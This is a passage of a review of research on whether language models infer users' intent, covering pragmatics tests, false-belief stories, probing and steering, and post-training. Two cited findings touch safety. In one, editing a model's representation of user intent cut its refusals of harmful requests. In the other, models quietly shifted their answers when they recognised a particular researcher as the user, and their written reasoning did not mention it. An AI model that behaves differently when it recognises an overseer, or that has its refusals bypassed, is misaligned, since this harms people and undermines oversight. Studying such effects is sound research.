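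Tamkin and colleagues use "human feedback data" to mean the data from the InstructGPT project together with model outputs that had received high ratings. A developer can use both for supervised fine-tuning, so the term does not imply reinforcement learning. The experiment compares base models with post-trained ones and cannot isolate the effect of any one training method. OpenAI had also not released the sizes of the post-trained models, so the comparison "at curie's size" relies on their names to indicate size.

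Tamkin and colleagues then obtained the same benefit without human feedback. They fine-tuned davinci on only 272 prompts, each a series of labelled sentences from four of the tasks, and tested it on the other two. It caught up with text-davinci-002 and seemed to do better over the first eight sentences. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied, so that the rule was never in doubt, brought no improvement, which shows that the benefit came from practice with ambiguity. The InstructGPT demonstrations may have supplied some of this practice by accident, since a number of them combined an instruction with a few examples. The 272 prompts are very unlikely to have taught davinci what a rabbi or a museum is, because they were about four other features, so fine-tuning probably taught it to use distinctions it could already make.

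The sentences are artificial, and there are only two rules to choose between. In a more realistic trial, text-davinci-002 had to write commands to create online storage for named people. Both examples in the prompt paired a Japanese name with a server in Japan, but the prompt didn't say whether the server should depend on the name. For people with other names, the model sometimes kept the Japanese server and sometimes picked another, and it switched far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one more example almost completely resolved the ambiguity.

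Even models that did very well at the labelling had trouble describing the task. When the researchers asked text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 to name the hidden category after 20 sentences, the models sometimes succeeded for religious leaders and proper nouns but mostly failed on the other tasks. A model can evidently act on an intent it can't explain, so tests that rely on explanations may miss some of what it has inferred.

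### Explaining why a speaker chose one reply

*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents ALTPRAG, a test built from pairs of possible replies to the same message. In one item, a colleague asks, "Are you going to the gym?" The two replies are "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" and "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the first is candid and the second is a joke between people who know each other. The model has to explain what the speaker intends by one reply and why someone might prefer it to the other.

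GPT-4o wrote 1,298 such items with reference explanations. Three of the researchers checked them and kept the 650 that all three approved. Each item had two replies, and the team asked about each reply separately, for a total of 1,300 questions. They tested 22 models, most of them open models available after each of three stages: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. GPT-4.1 graded the models' explanations from 1 to 10 against the references. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, and models trained with DPO generally scored 8 or more.

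GPT-4.1 also compared explanations from two training stages of the same model and chose the better one. The table shows how often it chose the later stage's explanation.

| Model | SFT against base | DPO against SFT | DPO against base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 80.2% | 89.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 72.4% | 76.9% | about 90% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 43.2% | 92.3% | 85.8% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 67.6% | 55.3% | 80.3% |
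| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 68.0% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.3% | 90.4% | 89.0% |

This comparison is cleaner than the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4 because each model's stages are public and follow one another. The exception is the largest OLMo model, whose base version beat its supervised fine-tuned version in 56.7% of comparisons but lost heavily to its DPO version. It seems more likely that both stages changed how the model wrote its explanations, and that GPT-4.1 rated the first change less favorably than the second. Supervised fine-tuning could also have damaged the model's grasp of what speakers intend, and DPO could have restored it.

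One published example shows how hard it is to separate a better reading of an exchange from wording that GPT-4.1 may favor. A painter asks for a ladder to be moved, and the possible replies are "Sure thing, I'll get it out of your way right now" and "Didn't realize it was in your way. I'll move it now." The 7-billion-parameter base model wrongly wrote that the second reply does not necessarily offer to move the ladder. The fine-tuned version avoided this mistake only because it did not discuss the second reply. The DPO version discussed both replies and described the second accurately. It also added remarks about appearing proactive and considerate, which may have raised its score from GPT-4.1 whether or not they reflected a better reading.

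Yu and colleagues also had people grade a sample. The correlation between human and AI grades was about 0.85 for base and fine-tuned models and 0.65 for DPO models, so the AI judge was least reliable where scores were highest. Even close agreement would not rule out a bias toward polished prose, since people like it too. The grading favoured base models in one respect, because the averages leave out nonsensical answers that GPT-4.1 marked as invalid, and a user would count those as failures.

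### Why the two studies disagree about base models

Ruis and colleagues found base models close to guessing, while Yu and colleagues credit them with considerable pragmatic competence. The tests differ in what they count as success. Suppose a model usually gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2 after the words "which means". Juan's reply, which implies "no", might change these to 0.45 and 0.35. The model has responded to the implicature, but it fails the item because "yes" is still more probable, whereas a written explanation can earn partial credit. A grade of 6 out of 10 for an explanation also isn't comparable to 60% accuracy, because nobody measured what grade an explanation would get if it paraphrased the reply and ignored the context.

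Yu and colleagues also put a prompt before each question to help base models answer like assistants. The AI judge may have favored polished prose, which would explain some of the gap between base and DPO models. That preference is unlikely to explain how well the base models did, because their prose was the least polished.

The models themselves had changed as well. Yu and colleagues reran the 2022 test on newer base models, with the same scoring and no solved examples:

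| Base model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B (2022 result) | 57.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 69.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 71.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 70.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 75.5% |

Neither a friendlier format nor an AI judge can explain these scores. A base model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as text-davinci-001 did after instruction training. In 2022, Ruis and colleagues extrapolated GPT-3's rate of improvement linearly and estimated that it would reach human accuracy at 642 billion parameters. More and better training text turned out to be a more efficient way to raise scores than adding parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and its 1.7-billion-parameter model also scored higher on ALTPRAG than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

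The two studies are therefore mostly compatible. Base models showed little of this competence when tested this way in 2022 and a good deal in 2025. It is less clear what the improvement shows about next-token prediction, because the test questions had been public for years and may have entered newer training text, and developers now often add assistant-style examples to pretraining. Yu and colleagues reran the test only on base models, so it is also unknown how much post-training still adds to these scores.

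### Training models on implied meaning

In 2024, Shengguang Wu and colleagues trained models on the same material about implied meaning using different methods, and found that preference training worked better than supervised fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues report that, according to Wu's team, preference training did not make the models worse at other tasks.

DPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning seems to depend on the training data. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) trained three small models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, on questions and indirect answers. For example, if someone asks, "Can you make a cake?" and the reply is "Can birds fly?", the reply means yes, because birds obviously can fly. When the training data gave only the correct label, "yes" or "no", DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning, as Wu and colleagues had found. When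 the data also included a written explanation of how the reply leads to the label, supervised fine-tuning did better in most cases. Including explanations raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

One reason may be that an explanation already gives the model information it would have to infer from a bare label, so contrasting the explanation with a wrong answer adds less. Sravanthi and colleagues also point out that DPO's penalty keeps a model near its starting point, while learning to write explanations requires larger changes. Their data may also have put DPO at a disadvantage. GPT-4o mini wrote the good explanations, but the bad ones came from 50 templates written by a linguist, so a model could learn to reject the templates without learning what was wrong with the reasoning.

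Training with explanations also helped on kinds of implied meaning that were not in the training data. On presuppositions, for example, accuracy was about 16% better than after training on labels. This is encouraging because a model trained on a narrow test may learn only that test. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), reinforcement learning on questions about what characters believe raised small models' scores on the datasets used for training, while scores on other datasets stagnated or fell. Models trained on one set of false-belief questions did slightly worse than before when questions about the same conversations required a list as the answer.

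In *PragReST* (2026), supervised fine-tuning first teaches a model to reason about alternatives to what was said, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for reaching the intended interpretation. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) instead puts an account of pragmatic theory into the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Where this works, the model already had some ability that it was not using.

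### Beliefs before and after post-training

What people want usually depends on what they believe. Suppose someone asks for help finding a book in a box, unaware that a friend has moved it to a basket. That person wants the book, not a search of the box. Psychologists use false-belief stories to test whether children can keep track of such mistaken beliefs, and they call the broader ability to reason about other people's mental states theory of mind.

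Two studies from 2026 used the same 192 short stories. In half of them a character sees an object being moved, and in the other half the character is absent when it is moved. Each story ends with a sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the", and the model's answer is whichever location it gives the higher probability. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open models. Only 14 reliably changed their answers according to whether the character had seen the move. Larger models did better, by about 8 percentage points for each unit increase in the logarithm of their size, but instruction tuning made no significant difference. The base model OLMo 2 13B and its instruction-tuned versions tied for the best score, 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people.

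In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) followed OLMo 2 throughout its training. They had checked that the stories did not appear in its training data. The table shows how often the models answered correctly at the end of pretraining.

| Story and final sentence | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character is mistaken, "thinks" | 56.2% | 93.8% | 97.9% |
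| Character is mistaken, no "thinks" | 4.2% | 54.2% | 83.3% |
| Character is right, "thinks" | 68.8% | 18.8% | 35.4% |
| Character is right, no "thinks" | 100% | 89.6% | 75.0% |

The top row overstates how well the 32B base model handles false beliefs, because the model gave the same answer to most of the "thinks" stories in which the character had seen everything. People tend to write "John thinks" when John may be wrong and "John knows" otherwise, and the model had evidently learned this association so strongly that it overrode the story. When the researchers changed the 7B instruction-tuned model's activations to imitate the effect of "thinks", its answers moved in the same direction. Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" biases human readers about as much as it biases the average model, but people are much better at noticing what a character has seen.

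Post-training did not remove the problem. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO improved accuracy on characters with mistaken beliefs more in the smaller OLMo 2 models than in the 32B model. Accuracy on characters with correct beliefs mostly stayed the same, but fell in the 32B model. Across all 17 models in the study, instruction tuning improved overall accuracy modestly and somewhat weakened the effect of the word "thinks", whereas training for step-by-step reasoning strengthened that effect. Kouwenhoven and colleagues asked whether rewarding a model for cooperating with users would teach it to take other people's perspectives. Their results suggest that it does so only slightly and unevenly.

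The change is much larger when the stories are about beliefs about beliefs. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models short texts in which Ben thinks a cup is blue while Anna knows that it is red. The model had to fill in the colour that Anna thinks Ben believes the cup to be. The base model Qwen2.5-7B chose the right colour 9% of the time, and its instruction-tuned version 94%. The base model scored below the 50% expected by chance because it usually gave the cup's real colour.

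Steele and colleagues conclude that the 85-point jump in one model came from post-training making it use an ability it already had. When they gave the base model a prompt that led it through the two steps, first what Ben believes and then how Anna sees it, its accuracy rose to about 100%. Ordinary solved examples had left it at 11%. One could object that recognizing the need for those two steps is a large part of understanding the sentence, and the prompt supplied them. Steele and colleagues treat the result as preliminary. They tried a second kind of story, about an object that someone moves, only on post-trained models. Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored 88% on the cups, scored around 60% on these stories and answered largely by the order in which the text mentioned the locations.

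### How frontier models score

GPT-4o and other frontier models made no mistakes on the story about the cup, but they do much worse on implicatures taken from real use. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT 5.2 and GPT 5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models, with and without extended reasoning. The models had to recognise an implicature, recognise when a speaker had cancelled one (as in "Some of them came. In fact, all of them did"), and work out what a listener should then believe.

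The models' accuracy ranged from 65% to 98% on tasks testing scalar implicatures, in which a weaker word such as "some" suggests that a stronger one does not apply. Accuracy ranged from 34% to 82% on conversational implicatures that the researchers had constructed, and from 20% to 46% on naturally occurring ones. Extended reasoning raised GPT 5.2's score on two of the three tasks with natural examples but lowered GPT 5.4's score on two of them.

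GPT-4's lead over the fine-tuned Cohere model also came mainly from implicatures that hardly depend on context. A model can learn what "some" suggests from many sentences because it suggests the same thing in nearly all of them. The tenant's "I don't want to sound angry" is a request to soften the email only because of what comes before it, so an assistant has to infer the request from that particular message.

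## Representing an intent and acting on it

Suppose someone tells an assistant about a birdhouse they have just built, hoping for praise, and the assistant suggests improvements. The model may not have recognized that the user wanted praise, or it may have recognized this and suggested improvements anyway. Researchers can't tell these cases apart by scoring only the model's answers, but in open models they can look for the difference in the computation that comes before the answer.

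A model processes text in a stack of layers. For every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and the model uses the activations at the last position to predict the next token. A model represents a sender's intent, in the thin sense, if these activations vary with that intent and can affect the reply.

### Probes and their controls

To train a probe, researchers run a model on messages whose intent they already know and record the activations at one layer and position. The usual probe for a choice between two intents is a logistic regression:

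$$P(\text{wants praise} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here h is the list of activations, w contains one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b but doesn't change the language model. If there were only two activations, h = (0.2, 1.0), and the probe had learned w = (2, −1) and b = 0, the sum would be −0.6 and the probability of "wants praise" would be about 35%.

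Real models have thousands of activations at each position. With more activations than messages, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore test the probe on messages it was not trained on, and repeat the procedure with shuffled labels to measure the accuracy chance alone produces. They also hold out whole wordings, because a probe might otherwise learn only that the word "proud" goes with one label. Finally, they train a second classifier on the messages' word counts. If it is as accurate as the probe, the information was already available in the word counts.

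*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) adds a check on the probe itself. Researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. A good probe is much more accurate on the real property than on the random labels. In tests on parts of speech, this gap was larger for simple linear probes than for small neural networks that identified parts of speech about as accurately.

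Even a probe that passes every check may find information the model never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with the task, yet a probe on one such network distinguished past from present with 82% accuracy, the same as for a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers started a network with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 84% to 60%.

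### Steering

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes, as the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) recommends. In steering, they add a direction v to the activations while the model is writing:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength. The direction can be the probe's weights, or the difference between the average activations for the two intents. In the example with two activations, a step of length 1 along the probe's weights raises the probe's estimate from 35% to 84%. This increase follows from the arithmetic alone, so it isn't evidence about the model. If the model uses the direction when it writes a reply, the step should change the reply more than an equally long step in a random direction does. The comparison is needed because any large disturbance can affect what a model writes.

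### Recognition or criticism

In *They Infer What You Meant* (July 2026), independent researcher Alex Kwon applied both methods to what a sender wants. Kwon wrote pairs of messages about 60 objects. Both messages in a pair ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Before that, the sender mentioned being proud of the object in one message and asked for blunt criticism in the other.

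Kwon trained the probe on activations from the point just before the reply. Because the endings matched, any difference there had to come from the earlier sentence. Each intent had eight wordings, and Kwon always tested the probe on a wording it had not seen. In the post-trained model Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's accuracy rose from 74% at layer 6 to 100% at layer 24 of 36. Accuracy was 48% with word counts, and never above 61% with shuffled labels at the layers reported.

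The probe was also 99% accurate on the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B. This is direct evidence for Andreas's prediction that base models represent writers' aims, and suggests that post-training did not create this distinction. It is weaker evidence that models learn the distinction from ordinary text, because pretraining data now often include assistant-style examples.

Word counts are also an easy baseline to beat. A classifier trained on them can't relate a new word to similar words in its training data, but the vectors a model assigns to individual words contain much of the information needed to do so. A classifier trained on the average of these vectors would have been a stronger comparison. The rise in accuracy through the layers suggests that the model does more than look up similar words, but doesn't show how much more.

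The probe might also have detected only the presence of an instruction, since only the senders who wanted criticism gave one. Kwon therefore wrote a version in which both senders made an explicit request, one of them to celebrate without giving notes. The probe still reached 95.5% to 100% at its best layer in four post-trained models, compared with 69% for word counts.

The models' replies were less reliable. When the sender wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B acknowledged the object without offering feedback only 65% of the time. Steering it towards recognition at layer 30 raised the share of these simple acknowledgments to 98%. Three people, including Kwon, judged a sample of replies without knowing which were steered. By majority vote, 71% of the unsteered replies and 100% of the steered ones respected the sender's wish.

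Kwon repeated the experiment on five more post-trained models:

| Model | Wish for recognition respected by default | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The probe distinguished the two intents perfectly in all six models, but only the first three showed a clear gap between representation and behaviour. Model size does not fully explain this difference, since Phi-3.5-mini is one of the smallest. Kwon suggests that some models may be more inclined to offer feedback.

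The sender's intent clearly affected the three models' replies, though less than it should have. The models offered feedback to 35% to 43% of senders who wanted recognition, but to 68% to 80% of those who asked for criticism. Kwon's claim that the models "discard" the intent at readout, the step from what a model represents to what it outputs, is therefore too strong.

### What the steering shows

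Steering Qwen2.5-3B towards criticism produced feedback for 17 of 24 messages, while steering it towards recognition produced feedback for 3, a difference of 14. None of 48 random directions produced as large a difference, but the most effective one produced a difference of 13.

Steering also overrode explicit requests. When Kwon steered the two smaller Qwen models towards recognition on messages that asked for criticism, the share of replies with feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one model and from 80% to 12% in the other. The added direction might therefore just suppress feedback. Kwon argues against this by showing that the added direction is almost perpendicular to one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. But Kwon estimated the second direction from few replies, and a poor estimate would probably be nearly perpendicular too.

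More importantly, Kwon chose which way to steer. Adding "recognition" to messages from people who wanted recognition gives the model the right answer. A better test would amplify whichever intent the model had already represented for each message. If the model then praised the proud senders more and criticised the work of the others more, its own representation of their intent would be causing the change.

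Prompts gave mixed evidence. Telling Qwen2.5-3B explicitly what the sender wanted raised its score from 65% to 93%, almost as high as steering did. But telling it to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered the score to 45%. This instruction should have helped if the model had identified what the sender wanted and only needed a reminder to use it. Kwon thinks the model treated the instruction as permission to offer help.

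The evidence is weaker when the sender only implies what they want. In another set of messages, the sender said the object was a birthday present for their mother, which suggests a wish for appreciation, or that it was going into a portfolio, which suggests a wish for scrutiny. The probe was 87% to 95% accurate, but a classifier using only word counts reached 65%. A probe might also pick up the warmth of a birthday present, so Kwon trained one on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones. It scored 83% on Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% on Llama 3.1 8B. These tests used post-trained models, so the base-model result covers only messages in which the sender said fairly plainly what they wanted.

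A third contrast involved people who described a difficulty and wanted either sympathy or a solution. Probes on the six post-trained models identified the implied wish 71% to 86% of the time, compared with 57% using word counts. This time, steering worked no better than random directions in the two models Kwon tested. The study covers a few contrasts in small open models, and a single researcher wrote the messages. Its best-supported finding is that a model can still represent a user's nearly explicit wish when it starts its reply.

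### Internal models of the user

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general representation of the user in three post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model about 58,000 conversations or single prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as education, mood and whether the user meant well.

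They then trained one linear map to compress the model's activations into 128 numbers, and another to write these numbers into a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. They adjusted both maps until the copy answered the questions much as the original had. The 128 numbers therefore capture how the model would answer questions about the user, whether or not those answers are true.

The researchers also edited the numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an edit to one attribute changed the model's answer about that attribute 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random edits. The edits also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time, so they were not very precise.

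In the most relevant experiment, Llama 3.1 8B acted on its representation of the user's intent. It refused harmful requests 98% of the time, but only 62% of the time when the researchers shifted that representation from malicious towards well-meaning without changing the requests. Random edits had a much weaker effect, and editing the model's representation of the user's gender had little more effect than random edits.

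But "intent" here has only two values, good and bad. The direction for intent was also almost the same as the directions for a hostile manner, distrust of AI and intolerance of errors, so the model may represent something like general hostility. That is much less specific than knowing that a tenant wants a grammar check and a calmer tone.

Holmov and colleagues trained probes on artificial prompts that spelled out or strongly hinted at users' characteristics. On a scale from 0 to 1, these probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Kwon's probe might have the same weakness. It correctly classified 23 messages that did not follow the template, but Kwon had written those too.

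Researchers outside the companies can't examine the activations of most frontier models, so they must study behaviour. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues varied who the user appeared to be in tasks where the user's identity should not have mattered. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 became 5 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would. Stated confidence also fell in 22 of 24 models from several companies. In the main experiments, the models' written reasoning mentioned recognising the user in fewer than 1% of trials. The study concerns users' identities, not their goals, but it shows that a model's written reasoning can leave out an inference about the user that affects its answers.

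### Gaps in other tasks

Probes often find information that a model's answers do not reflect. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 98.2% on a measure of how well it ranked dangerous medical cases above harmless ones. The model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the dangerous cases. The two percentages measure different things, because a model can rank cases well and still flag too few, but the answers did miss more than half of the dangerous cases. Unlike Kwon, the researchers could not correct these errors by intervening on the model's internals.

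Evidence is mixed on whether such gaps disappear as models grow. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared probes with models' answers to questions such as which letter a word ends with. Across 16 models, the gap was widest in small models, and in the largest the answers were as accurate as the probe. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), however, found a gap that persisted at 14 billion parameters. In sentences like "Anna promised Ben to leave", a probe always identified who would leave, while the model's answers were right 79% of the time. Passing the model's activations through its output layer also gave 79%, so the activations evidently contained the answer in a form that the output layer could not use.

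A gap between what a model represents and what it outputs can also appear during pretraining. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a base model's output layer lags behind its other layers early in training. When researchers combined activations from an early stage of training with the output layer from a later stage, the model predicted text better.

A model may recognise that a question is ambiguous and still not perform the grounding act of asking for clarification. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a probe can detect ambiguous questions from a small number of a model's neurons. *AmbiSteer* (2026) tried to use such information to steer models that read both images and text towards asking for clarification. On one set of ambiguous questions, Qwen3-VL asked for clarification 3% of the time with steering alone, 44% with an instruction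 alone, and 92% with both.

### How post-training changes the readout

Jochen Laubrock, a psychologist at the University of Potsdam, published the most detailed study of what post-training does to such gaps, *Represented but misread*, in November 2026. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions, all with 4 to 12 billion parameters. One task was to decide whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The study concerns judgements about texts, so it does not directly show how models handle users' intent.

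Laubrock scored the models by how strongly they leaned towards each answer. Imagine picking one AI text and one human text at random. The AUC is the probability that the model leans further towards "AI" for the AI text. Laubrock converts it into a sensitivity score:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUC})$$

The function z turns a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that guesses has an AUC of 50% and a d′ of 0. An AUC of 76% gives a d′ of about 1, and a negative d′ means the model tends to get the order backwards.

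Probes separated the two kinds of text well, with median scores from 1.35 for short chat messages to 3.70 for textbook summaries. Simple word counts did just as well, so the clues were ordinary differences in style. Yet the models' own answers were often close to chance or below it, and post-training lowered their d′ by 0.34 on average. For example, Qwen3 8B's d′ on newspaper articles fell from −0.36 to −1.01, meaning that it ordered about 40% of pairs correctly before post-training and about 24% afterwards.

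The result was the opposite on a task where models had to say whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. Probes were perfect on all six base models, but several of the models answered badly. The table shows d′ for the answers of two models whose developers released each training stage. The highest possible d′ on the negated statements was 4.54.

| Task | Model | Base | After SFT | After all post-training |
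|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote a textbook summary | OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| Who wrote a textbook summary | Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Whether a negated statement is true | OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Whether a negated statement is true | Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all of the change in both directions. Preference training added little, though there were exceptions, such as OLMo 3 Instruct, whose judgements of chat messages got worse only during DPO. A change in an assistant's behaviour therefore may not come from human preferences, even if its developers used them.

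Laubrock copied activations from one version of a model into another at selected tokens to find where the models had changed. On the authorship task, copying the activations of the text had no effect at the middle layer, but copying those at the question and answer cue after it transferred the whole difference between the two versions. Post-training had apparently changed how the model used its representation of the text to answer the question.

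The division was less clear for negated statements. In OLMo 2, copying the activations of the statement itself at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the representation of the statement as well, even though a probe of the base model could already classify the statements as true or false without error. Laubrock sees the results as partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

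### The effect of 2,000 labelled examples

The fine-tuning data may explain the opposite results. OLMo 2's data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but Laubrock found none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. To test whether such examples matter, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 extra judgements of who had written a news text. The table shows d′ for the model's answers.

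| Texts judged | No extra examples | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New texts like those in training | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Articles from a local newspaper | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Short chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

The correct examples greatly improved the answers on three kinds of text but barely changed the results of probes on the texts' own activations. On chat messages, the same examples made the answers worse than chance. The model had learned to rely on features that distinguish AI from human writing in news, but in these chats those features indicate the opposite. Its answers to individual chats closely followed the output of a probe that Laubrock trained on news texts in the base model.

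A small amount of training can thus determine which of a model's existing representations control an answer, and so make the answer better or worse. The experiment does not explain why official post-training made authorship judgements worse, because fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the decline.

If intent works the same way, a model that already distinguishes between wanting praise and wanting criticism could learn to act on that distinction from a few thousand demonstrations. It could also learn a rule that works only in familiar cases, such as praising anyone who uses the word "proud". It would then compliment an author who writes "I'm proud of this draft, so tear it apart".

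### Whether an unused representation is understanding

Kwon concludes, with good reason, that a model which offers unwanted feedback usually "gets it" but fails to act on it. A manager may understand that a colleague wants congratulations and still list the flaws in the colleague's work out of habit. There is even less reason to expect a base model to act on the intent it represents, because its training does not reward helping anyone.

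The case against is that the manager's knowledge has other effects. The manager could say what the colleague wanted, feel awkward about the list afterwards, or choose a card with the right message. If a state has no such effects and only a researcher's probe can find it, calling it the model's understanding is like saying that a tree understands its age because a botanist can count its rings. Holmov and colleagues take a similar view, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom beliefs are whatever best explains and predicts behaviour. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which found that models encode the direction of cause and effect better than they report it, also declines to call this understanding in the human sense.

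The states in these studies affect what the models do, whereas the second view seems right about states that do nothing. The models Kwon tested gave more feedback to people who asked for it, and Llama 3.1 8B refused fewer harmful requests when it represented the user as well-meaning. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), changing a model's representation of its opponent's strategy moved its play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

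A better question is therefore how widely a model uses a representation, rather than whether it uses it at all. A model that represents a sender's wish for recognition might use that representation to choose a warm opening but not to decide whether to add suggestions. It would understand the sender better than a model that gives everyone the same reply, but less well than a friend who could also explain what the sender wanted and remember it the next day. Even wide use might not make the representation about the sender's wish, because what it represents may also depend on what training selected it for.

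## Whether post-training teaches understanding or brings out what is there

Laubrock's results suggest that a little training can change which of a base model's existing representations control its answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already made a much broader claim in *LIMA*, the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for post-training, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a question as a quiz, a homework sheet or a help page. On this view, post-training mainly teaches it to continue the question as a help page.

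The usual argument for the hypothesis runs as follows:

1. A small change is enough to make a base model follow instructions well.
2. A small change cannot give a model much new knowledge or ability.
3. Therefore, the model already had most of the knowledge and ability it uses to follow instructions.

If this is right, base models can already infer much of what people are asking for, and they fail as assistants because they use that information for something other than fulfilling the request. Researchers have tested the first claim with smaller and smaller changes.

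### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, LLaMA, on 1,000 requests and responses, without preference training. They took 750 of these examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the others themselves. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They rated its response equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. LIMA also did better than a copy of LLaMA that the team fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from another collection.

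Simply adding examples did not seem to help. When the researchers trained a smaller model on up to 16 times as much data from the same source, ChatGPT's ratings of its responses stayed about the same. More varied requests and better responses in the training data did raise the ratings.

None of the 1,000 examples was a conversation with several turns. LIMA could still refer to what a user had said earlier, but 15 of its 42 replies in test conversations failed to do what the user asked. After the researchers added 30 sample dialogues to the training data, 1 of 46 replies failed. Thirty dialogues are very few to learn from, so LLaMA had probably learned how conversations work from its pretraining text, and the dialogues got it to use this knowledge as an assistant.

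### A prompt and no training

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked at which tokens post-training changes. They had an assistant answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each step they gave the base model the request and the assistant's answer so far, and checked how it ranked the assistant's next token. In their main comparison, that token was also the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Across three pairs of models, 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these were words that set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or were part of refusals and safety warnings.

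These figures make the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model was always continuing an answer that the assistant had begun. If it wrote alone and had a 77.7% chance of agreeing at each token, it would match only three or four tokens on average before its first departure, and might then write something quite different. Lin and colleagues found that disagreements were most common near the start, where a few words can decide whether the text becomes an answer at all. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) make a similar point with a chess example in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. A weak program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but it could be very hard to work out which moves to change, and how.

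Lin and colleagues also showed that a base model can write whole answers by itself if it has the right prompt. Their 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, describes a helpful and honest assistant and gives three sample requests with answers. It stays the same for every request. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The table shows the average ratings.

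| Model | Base model, simple template | Base model, URIAL prompt | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

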